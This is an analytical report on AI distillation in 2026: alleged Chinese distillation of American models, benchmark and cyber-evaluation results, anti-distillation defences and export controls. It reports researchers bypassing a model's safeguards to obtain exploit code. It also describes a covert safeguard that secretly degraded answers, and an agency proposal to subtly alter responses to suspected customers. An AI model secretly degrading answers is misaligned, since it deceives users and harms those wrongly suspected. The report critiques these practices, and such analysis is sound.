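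There are better reasons to think that DeepSeek gained little. The models in those experiments had never learned to reason at length, whereas DeepSeek had been training its own reasoning models for a year. Grading an answer or rewriting a sensitive reply also takes far fewer than 10,000 tokens, so the range in the table is probably too high for DeepSeek. The effect on V4 was therefore probably small, but 150,000 good examples of a skill that DeepSeek's models lacked could still have mattered, and Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected.

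Interconnects gives more weight to the larger campaigns. It estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects says a set ten times as large would have been reasonable. It still doubts that Claude's outputs were a crucial factor, because a teacher model's text is hard to fit into an existing training recipe.

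### Teachers that appeared after their students

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models came out after that, so they can't have contributed to the original versions. DeepSeek later released several updates, and the table matches each of the eight with the first update that could plausibly have used it.

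| Model on the agencies' list | Release | First DeepSeek update that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | February to April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 (experimental version), September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

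A ninth, "GPT-4 Nano", is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

Most of the list makes sense if the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. An analysis of characteristic words also fits this reading. According to Epoch AI, it showed that DeepSeek's outputs first resembled those of OpenAI's models and later Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give such evidence, because it has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

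Later versions don't resolve every problem, because the agencies date this activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. The most likely explanation is that the agencies combined records from different periods. Their lists contain similar slips elsewhere. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Gemini 3 Pro, one of M2's alleged teachers, came out. Moonshot's alleged teachers include gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, and both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one model.

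These errors don't cast much doubt on the claim that Chinese companies collected American outputs on a large scale. They matter more for claims about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Without the models released after R1, the agencies' list contains only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one small model, none of which wrote long reasoning traces. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models when R1 appeared. But the list doesn't include o1, the obvious source at the time. The advisory is therefore weak evidence that R1 learned to reason from an American model.

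The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that the figure covered only the official training of that model and excluded earlier research and experiments.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, after a US government directive barred foreigners from using it, according to Asia Times. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access through its own platforms on 1 July. The public could therefore use Fable for about 18 days before K3 launched on 16 July.

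Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said that nobody could distill that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company had trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a world record, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Both counted from 1 July and left out the three days in June. They also rebutted a stronger claim than Kratsios had made. Moonshot would have pretrained K3 long before Fable appeared, so the question is whether it used Fable's outputs late in training.

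Three days is long enough to collect a useful dataset. At the rate Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, a company would complete 1.9 million exchanges in that time. MiniMax had also shown that a prepared team can switch to a new model within a day. Moonshot would then have had about five weeks before the launch, probably enough for a round of fine-tuning.

The later stages are harder to fit into the available time, because training and merging K3's nine specialists must have taken much longer. If the specialists were already in training by June, Fable's text arrived too late to help start their training. Lambert concludes that Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models.

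Requests to Fable from Moonshot, or from someone acting for it, could also have been for testing. Moonshot's launch post compares K3 with Fable on dozens of tests. Some of Fable's scores came from public rankings, but others came from new tests run with Moonshot's own settings, and a third party ran at least one set. The September advisory does say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3, but gives no amounts or dates.

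So Fable may have contributed to the last stage of K3's training, but it can't account for most of K3's abilities. Older Claude models are a more plausible source. Anthropic had detected Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges by February, five months before the launch, and the agencies list several earlier Claude versions among Moonshot's teacher models.

### K3's uneven scores

K3 came close to the best American models on general tests. In Arena, where people choose between models' outputs, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed both models overall.

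| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (software) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| APEX-Agents (professional tasks) | 37.6 | 43.3 | 39.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

The models ran in different software on some of these tests, so gaps of a few points mean little.

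K3 did much worse at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describe two main tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In ExploitBench, a model tries to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In "The Last Ones", it tries to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

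| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

K3 conquered the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as an explanation for the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a training set made from Claude's outputs would contain few examples of such help. A model trained on it could come close to Claude in ordinary programming and still be far behind in hacking. The institutes switched off the American models' filters for the test, so they measured abilities that an outside customer could hardly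 have copied.

The explanation fits the cyber scores, but K3 also trailed Fable by ten points on Humanity's Last Exam and by nearly six on APEX-Agents, where Claude's filters would block few of the questions. A shortage of computing power could produce the same pattern, since training a model to write exploits by reinforcement learning takes very long attempts in specialised environments. Moonshot may also have chosen its training tasks partly to do well on popular benchmarks. According to Interconnects, the way Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks makes them appear closer to the frontier than they are.

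The testing conditions may have made the gap look larger. The institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they stopped each network attempt at 100 million tokens. A model that writes at great length might have got further without that limit. But the limit would not explain why K3 failed to gain full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

A result from April also counts against The Decoder's explanation. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten flaws that his team had found in real systems, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. The flaws weren't public, so no model could have memorised them. GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model that critics accused their developers of copying, though two newer American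 models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did better than GLM-5.1. If the Chinese models did learn from Claude, its refusals did not stop them from outperforming it at this kind of hacking. However, ten flaws are a small sample, and breaking into a website takes different skills from exploiting V8.

A fairer test would compare K3 with an equally capable model whose developer had used no Claude outputs. If K3 were worse than that model only in subjects that Claude refuses to discuss, distillation would be the better explanation. GLM-5.2 isn't a suitable comparison because the agencies accuse its developer of distilling Claude too.

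### A several-fold saving against a tenfold gap

Epoch AI has made the most careful attempt to estimate the gain, starting from the difference in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A company with less computing power can compensate by inventing better methods, copying published ones or learning from a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI expects the first two to do little to narrow the gap, since richer companies can also invent and copy. It considers distillation the most promising of the three and guesses that it reduces the computing power a developer needs several-fold.

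The guess combines three rough comparisons. On GPQA, DeepSeek's small students matched models that had used several times more pretraining computation, and on mathematics they matched models that had used at least hundreds of times more. Olmo 3 needed a sixth as many tokens as similar open models, though distillation was one of several improvements. OpenAI's "mini" models appear to have several times fewer parameters than their teachers and do only slightly worse on various tests. Epoch AI assumes that DeepSeek's students learned from R1's token probabilities, but they learned from text alone, so the first comparison is more relevant to an API customer than Epoch AI suggests.

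If "several-fold" means a factor of three to five, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to roughly twofold to threefold. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the saving applies to training one model and not to a company's whole budget. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If final runs take a fifth of a company's budget and distillation makes them four times cheaper, the company saves only 15% of its total spending, unless distillation also lets it skip some experiments.

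Lambert thinks distillation matters less each year. When reinforcement learning was a small part of training, most of the improvement over the base model came from fine-tuning, and a better teacher helped a great deal. Developers now put far more work into the stages after fine-tuning. He also points out that anyone can train on the outputs of GLM or K3, yet other developers haven't caught up with those models by fine-tuning on their text. This is good evidence that distillation isn't sufficient, but it may still be important, because a useful starting point can save months.

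*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by Beren Millidge, makes a similar case. Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills from other models. In his experience, the harder problems in reinforcement learning are building varied environments that a model can't cheat and dealing with unreliable graders, while a shortage of first successes rarely holds up training. He therefore expects that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese developers much.

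The conclusion depends on what developers ask the American models for. Anthropic describes bulk requests for training tasks and grades, which are the parts Millidge considers difficult, so a closed model could help with more than the cold start. Lambert replies that there were very few grading requests and that nobody could afford to use a model like Fable throughout reinforcement learning. That makes grading during a full run unlikely, but it doesn't show how much the training tasks helped.

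Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of China's leading laboratories, thinks the gain varies by company. In his newsletter Interconnected, he argues that independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distill because they lack good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that sell expert-written answers, and one team told his group that the local suppliers it had tried were unreliable. Laboratories inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business. Xu expected losing access to American models would hurt the independents most, but only temporarily, because China could build a data industry fairly quickly.

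Before Anthropic's letter about Alibaba became public, Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught any large company distilling. In the letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than twice as many exchanges as MiniMax. This weakens Xu's account but doesn't refute it, because a rich company that trains many models may use more of Claude's outputs even if it needs them less. But Alibaba evidently still found those outputs of some value despite having its own data.

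The agencies reach a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development. The inference has some force, because companies don't maintain thousands of accounts, or redirect their traffic overnight, for worthless data. But the effort shows only that the data was worth more to them than it cost, and API outputs are cheap compared with training a frontier model. The agencies may have classified evidence about what happened after the companies collected the data, but they have published none. Anthropic makes the more moderate claim that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

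The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. The agencies ask how much the outputs of American models contributed to existing Chinese models, while Lambert, Millidge and Xu mostly ask how much worse Chinese models would become without those outputs. Because other teacher models are available, American outputs could have contributed a lot to a model even if its developer would have done nearly as well without them.

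### The gap in late 2026

If distillation were enough for Chinese developers to keep pace with American ones, their models should trail American models by a small, steady margin. Published measures give conflicting results on whether they have.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI's overall capability measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence's performance gap | 6% behind, from 9% in May |
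| July | UK institute's measure of hacking ability | Open models four to seven months behind |
| September | Mozilla report on open models | Four months behind |
| October | Performance gap in the Chinese state press | About 3% behind |
| December | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points behind |

The first three figures come from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). The next two come from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

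Two developers' models can have similar test scores even if one developer reached that level much earlier. Most leading models now score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, for example, so the percentage gap between them is small. A measure that includes harder and newer tasks is more informative about the frontier.

By that standard, the gap has widened since the summer. On 8 December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that American models held all top ten places on the index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. The gap was 4 points in January, but Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. A clearer comparison covers little more than a month, in which the best American score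 rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

Huxiu partly blames restrictions on distillation and China's shortage of computing power for the wider gap. The timing fits, since American companies tightened their defences during the year. But they also released several stronger models in the autumn and used AI for more of their own research, either of which would have widened the gap anyway. The new weighting may also have exposed the Chinese models' existing weaknesses on private questions. The wider gap does suggest that whatever Chinese developers still get from American models is not enough to keep them level.

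### Data that could measure the effect

The most direct evidence would come from a developer that trained two copies of the same model. One would be fine-tuned on the developer's usual data, including Claude's outputs. For the other, the developer would replace those outputs with the same number of examples from the best teacher model it could legally use. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning, and the difference in their final scores would measure what access to Claude added. Removing Claude's outputs without replacing them would exaggerate the difference, because a developer without access to Claude would use other examples. Moonshot, MiniMax or Alibaba could run this experiment, but a result in their favour would convince few people unless outsiders could check the data.

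Anthropic could publish useful evidence on this question without the Chinese developers' help. It watched MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model, and it knows which subjects the requests covered and when they arrived. If the new model improved on MiniMax's earlier releases much more in those subjects than in others, that would be evidence that the campaign helped. It would not be conclusive, because a company that collects data on coding probably also does more reinforcement learning on coding.

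Researchers could separate the two by studying sudden losses of access. They would need the dates on which each developer lost access to a particular model, the amount of traffic that moved to other routes, and test scores from before and after. They could then compare developers that lost access with similar ones that kept it. Fable's suspension in June was too short for this, and it affected everyone at once. Training records would help most, particularly the share of fine-tuning text from each teacher model and the trained model's scores after every stage. With those, researchers could see whether an early advantage from Claude's examples survived later reinforcement learning.

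## Which of these routes can access controls close?

Access controls can close some of these routes for a while, but no control closes all of them. Most of the controls in the table below govern what a provider sells or publishes, so they can't stop a developer from using reinforcement learning to train a model on its own attempts. Chip export controls limit that kind of training the most, because it can take thousands of chips, and limit fine-tuning on another model's answers the least, because it takes far fewer.

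| Control | Fine-tuning on a closed model's traces | Closed model as grader | Closed model writes problems | Learning from open-weight models | In-house reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Partial | None | None | None | None |
| Identity and region checks | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | None |
| Usage monitoring | Partial | Partial | Weak | None | None |
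| Altered responses | Weak to partial | Untested | Untested | None | None |
| Watermarks | Detection only | None | None | None | None |
| Withheld release | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | None |
| Chip export controls | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |

A "strong" control nearly closes the route while it is in force. A "partial" control makes the route clearly slower, more expensive or less useful, and a "weak" one would not delay a determined developer for long. "Untested" means that the experiments described below did not cover the case.

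The open-weight column is nearly empty because people who download a model run it on their own machines, where the provider has no accounts to check or traffic to monitor. They can also read the full reasoning, and they can leave out any watermark because they control how the model generates text.

### Hiding the reasoning

A provider that hides reasoning sends the customer only the model's answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning trace. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that OpenAI summarises traces for its o-series models and Anthropic does so for Claude 4.

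The traces are worth protecting, since Ye and colleagues' student learned far more from a few hundred detailed solutions than from 100,000 ordinary ones.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested removing reasoning alongside other defences. A Qwen teacher model with 14 billion parameters answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Software then altered the answers in one of nine ways, and a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters trained on the result. The table shows the student's scores for four of the nine alterations. The last column gives the teacher's own score after the alteration, which reflects the quality a paying customer would get.

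| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Customer, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Heaviest rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

Removing reasoning was the only measure that made the student model much worse, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming skill was largely unaffected because code already contains the logic of the solution. This is a serious gap in the defence, since coding was a main target of the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

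The mathematics result probably exaggerates what a commercial provider would achieve. Removing the working from a finished solution shouldn't change whether its answer is right, yet the teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The software presumably damaged many answers along with the reasoning, and the student then trained on them. Jiang also ran the teacher with its private reasoning switched off, so the defence removed the visible explanation. Commercial providers usually return that explanation and hide only the private trace. Chang and colleagues cite research in which answers and short summaries gave a student much of the benefit of the original traces.

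Hiding a model's reasoning trace doesn't stop a developer from using the model to grade answers or write new problems, because the grades and problems appear in the visible answer. It also removes one way for honest customers to check the model's work, since they can see a wrong result but not the hidden step that caused it.

### Checking accounts and traffic

Providers use identity and region checks to decide who can open an account. Anthropic says its checks failed to keep out the Chinese developers' campaigns. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers and use intermediaries that obscure who the real customer is. The checks make a campaign more expensive, but on this evidence they don't stop it. They also shut out honest people in blocked countries and require other customers to prove who they are.

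Monitoring usage for patterns that ordinary customers rarely produce works best against routes that need many requests. In Meta's experiment with generated problems, the agent needed about 8,600 rounds to produce 1,300 accepted questions, few enough to pass for a small company's traffic. Grading a model's attempts throughout a reinforcement-learning run can take more than a million requests. A provider can stall the run by closing the accounts, but it has to notice the requests quickly, because a company working at the rate Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would send a million in less than two days. Fine-tuning can resemble either case, since useful trace collections have ranged from about a thousand examples to more than a million.

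Fable 5 combines monitoring with an automatic response. Its classifiers, small AI systems that screen each request, cover distillation as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable sends certain distillation requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Honest customers whose requests are rerouted still get an answer, but the protection is limited because Opus 4.8 is also a strong teacher, and the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from.

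More than 95% of sessions don't trigger the classifiers, The Decoder reports, but some customers encounter them more often. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. That figure includes flags of every kind, so suspected distillation may account for little of it.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

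### Altering the answers

A provider can also change the text itself so that a student learns less from it. Jiang points out that anything useful to a customer tends to be useful for training as well. Rewording every answer left Jiang's student slightly better at mathematics than before and broke some of the code that customers would have received. Giving wrong answers to 30% of the prompts made the student somewhat worse at conversation and hardly affected its mathematics or programming, but it would have reduced the accuracy of the mathematics answers customers received from 78.4% to 60.0%.

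These results come from one pair of related models and a student that trained on everything it received. Jiang's main results also omit the student's scores before training, so it isn't clear how much the student learned from the teacher.

Editing reasoning traces has had much larger effects. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the teacher first solves the problem as usual. A small model then reduces the solution to an outline, software merges some of the steps, and the teacher rewrites the outline in dense, formal prose. The final answer stays the same. The paper compares this method with two older ones on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher towards words that should make a student worse, and DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer for the same purpose.

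| Method | Teacher | Llama student, 3 billion | Qwen student, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.7 | 66.3 | 74.2 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7 | 28.4 | 38.9 |
| DOGe | 91.8 | 61.9 | 72.8 |
| Edited traces | 90.7 | 19.0 | 11.2 |

Editing roughly doubled the processing required for each answer. It also deliberately made the explanations harder to follow. A language model scored the edited text at most 6.2% lower than the original for naturalness, but that score doesn't measure the loss to someone using the service to learn algebra, who needs the intermediate steps that the editing removes.

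Li and colleagues trained their student models on the edited text without processing it first. Libon and colleagues used antidistillation sampling to show how much that choice can matter. They describe a would-be copier by its query budget $Q$ (how many requests it can make), its data budget $D$ (how many different problems it has) and the features of the API it uses. Earlier tests had assumed one request per problem, so $Q = D$, and no processing of the collected text. Under those assumptions the defence looked good, lowering the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%.

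Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 problems, at five strengths of the defence. Simple text cleaning, which takes no extra requests, recovered much of the performance the student had lost. With at least twice as many requests as problems, the student recovered almost all of it at the three weakest strengths. With a large enough query budget and an API feature that Anthropic has removed from its recent models, it recovered nearly all of it at all five. Whether the defence passes an evaluation could therefore depend on the query budget and API that the evaluators assume.

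One request per problem is also an unrealistic limit, because honest customers ask again when a defence makes answers worse. If a model solves every problem 70% of the time, a customer needs on average $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, requests for each correct answer. A provider can't easily allow a copier fewer requests than everyone else, so the query budget should be larger when a defence degrades answers more. When Libon and colleagues set the budget this way, the student recovered almost completely even at the stronger settings.

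Edited traces may be harder to defeat, because a student can't clean up steps that are missing, but they need the same kind of test before anyone relies on them. A developer that notices its student getting worse can drop the data, so a defence can at most make the answers worthless. The three agencies say Chinese companies already have sophisticated systems for spotting such countermeasures.

All of these experiments concerned fine-tuning. A provider could also return misleading grades or flawed problems, but a developer can check samples of both.

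### The agencies' advice and the wrongly suspected customer

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that American AI companies take three immediate actions. The first is to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. The second is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation requests, to make the data less valuable. The third is to share information with cloud platforms and resellers, since a campaign spread over several companies may look ordinary to each.

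Information sharing between providers addresses a weakness in monitoring by a single company, but it can also spread a mistaken suspicion about a customer from one provider to others.

Honest customers will sometimes match the warning signs. A start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular, or a university team running a benchmark, can reach its usage limit on the first day. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them belonging to a distillation campaign, and its detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 22,500 accounts correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts, that share would rise to more than four fifths.

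A customer who gets subtly worse answers may put faulty code into a product without ever learning why it failed, whereas one who loses an account knows about it and can complain. In Jiang's test, wrong answers harmed customers more than they harmed the student. Restricting the changes to suspects would spare most customers, but those wrongly suspected would suffer the full harm.

Anthropic had tried covert changes in June, for a different purpose. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model's safety documentation described a safeguard, "not visible to the user", that weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours, researchers including Lambert protested, and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised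 and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might get more false alarms as it refined its classifiers.

The agencies' proposal has the same difficulty. Subtle changes work only if the copier doesn't notice them, so a provider can't tell suspected customers about them without weakening the defence. Openly refusing a request or passing it to a weaker model does less to mislead a copier, but it gives an honest customer the chance to object.

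### Watermarks

A watermark can help show afterwards that a student model learned from a particular teacher, but it doesn't stop the student from learning. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, in which a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice between equally suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey".

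Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text, and not as a defence against distillation. It has several limits for that purpose. The pattern is sparse in facts and code, where often only one word is right, so it is weakest in the coding answers that Chinese developers allegedly sought. A complete rewrite of the text removes it. The watermark doesn't identify the customer who received the text, so Anthropic would need account records to show how a developer got it. It also can't reveal the use of a teacher model that only graded answers or wrote problems.

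Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality, speed or price. It can still harm honest users if people misunderstand what it shows. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press office that uses Claude to tidy or translate its own writing could have the document marked as AI-generated. Anthropic replies that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. A translation does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

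### Withholding a model, and the June directive

A provider can also refuse to sell a model, or sell it only to a few customers. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 in this way, giving it to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. This is the strongest control over access to a closed model, because nobody can train on answers they can't get. It also costs the provider the most revenue and deprives honest customers of the model. It is much less effective for open-weight models, because a developer can withhold new ones but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

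In June 2026 the US government forced a closure of this kind, though apparently not because of distillation. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's directive, and describes it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this type.

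The government cited national security, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

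The directive applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. It objected that a narrow weakness in the safeguards didn't justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

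Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), and Fable returned the next day.

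A rule against Chinese access to a particular model could meet the same obstacle. Until providers can verify who is using an account, they may have to cut off everyone to exclude some foreigners completely. A shutdown also can't take back answers that developers have already collected, which in Fable's case could have been three days' worth.

### Chip controls compared with API controls

Chip export controls limit the hardware that a Chinese developer can buy, whatever it wants to train. They also cost American manufacturers sales and affect Chinese universities and businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. They have little effect on fine-tuning, which takes relatively little computation. Muennighoff and colleagues' run on a thousand traces took about seven GPU-hours, and even at Inkling's scale, fine-tuning used a small fraction of the post-training computation. When a developer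 uses a closed model to grade answers or write problems, that model runs on its provider's chips. A developer that learns from an open-weight teacher has to run the teacher itself, which takes some hardware but far less than training a frontier model.

Reinforcement learning is different, because the developer needs its own chips to generate every rollout. But chip controls only partially close this route. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero despite them, and the US government accuses Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips abroad. Limits on AI chips also don't affect the ordinary processors that run most practice environments.

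American officials worry that API access makes up for the missing chips. The three agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to reduce its computing and research costs. The computation that goes into the answers themselves is fairly small. Take the highest estimate for Alibaba, 720 billion tokens, and assume a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At about two operations per parameter, generating the text takes

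$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 7.2 \times 10^{11} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Microsoft's pretraining run for MAI-Thinking-1, with 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$, or 44 times as many. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real ratio is smaller.

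A developer with API access saves much more computation by skipping the search for good solutions, which takes longest when its own model rarely succeeds. API access is therefore a good substitute for chips when the developer's model can hardly do a task, but a poor one when the model already succeeds fairly often.

If distillation mainly provides a cold start for reinforcement learning, API controls slow a developer's entry into new fields, but progress after that depends mostly on chips. API controls would matter much more if the agencies are right that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, because closing the API would then cut off the main source of improvement. R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 support the first view, at least in mathematics and code. So does the failure of other developers to catch up by fine-tuning on text generated by strong open-weight models.

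On that view, chip limits look like the better tool, because reinforcement learning uses chips for as long as it runs, whereas anyone can copy a dataset once it leaks. Even if API controls worked perfectly, developers could still distill open-weight models, which trail the American frontier by perhaps four to nine months. In fields where those models are good teachers, API controls can therefore gain roughly that much time at most.

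Closing the API may achieve more than it appears to, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and may have been trained partly on the outputs of American models. If closing it slowed their progress, the free models that anyone can use as teachers would fall further behind the frontier. Controls on API access and on chips also reinforce each other. A developer that loses its teacher has to replace it with more sampling, which takes chips, and a developer short of chips has more to gain from a teacher. In February, Anthropic made a similar case for keeping both controls, arguing that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

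The case for using both is sound, but it doesn't justify equally strict API controls in every field. API controls can delay a developer most in fields where open-weight models are still weak and a first set of good solutions is hard to find. In competition mathematics, a Chinese developer can use free teacher models or its own model, so stricter controls would mostly burden honest customers.

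## How do governments define improper distillation?

The US government accepts distillation as a technique but objects when foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, use it on American models without permission. American definitions differ on whether the copying must also be large-scale or deceptive. Chinese critics reply that American universities and companies use the same technique without anyone calling it theft.

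The American case against improper distillation rests largely on national security. Officials fear that abilities copied from American models will reach China's armed forces and police. Distillation could also make limits on chip exports less effective, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

### Military research, purchases and use

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reviews dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026. In the clearest military example, members of a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, trained small models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise computer code. They reported that the summaries were about as good as GPT-3.5's. In another project, researchers at Xidian University,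 working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, had OpenAI's InstructGPT answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand.

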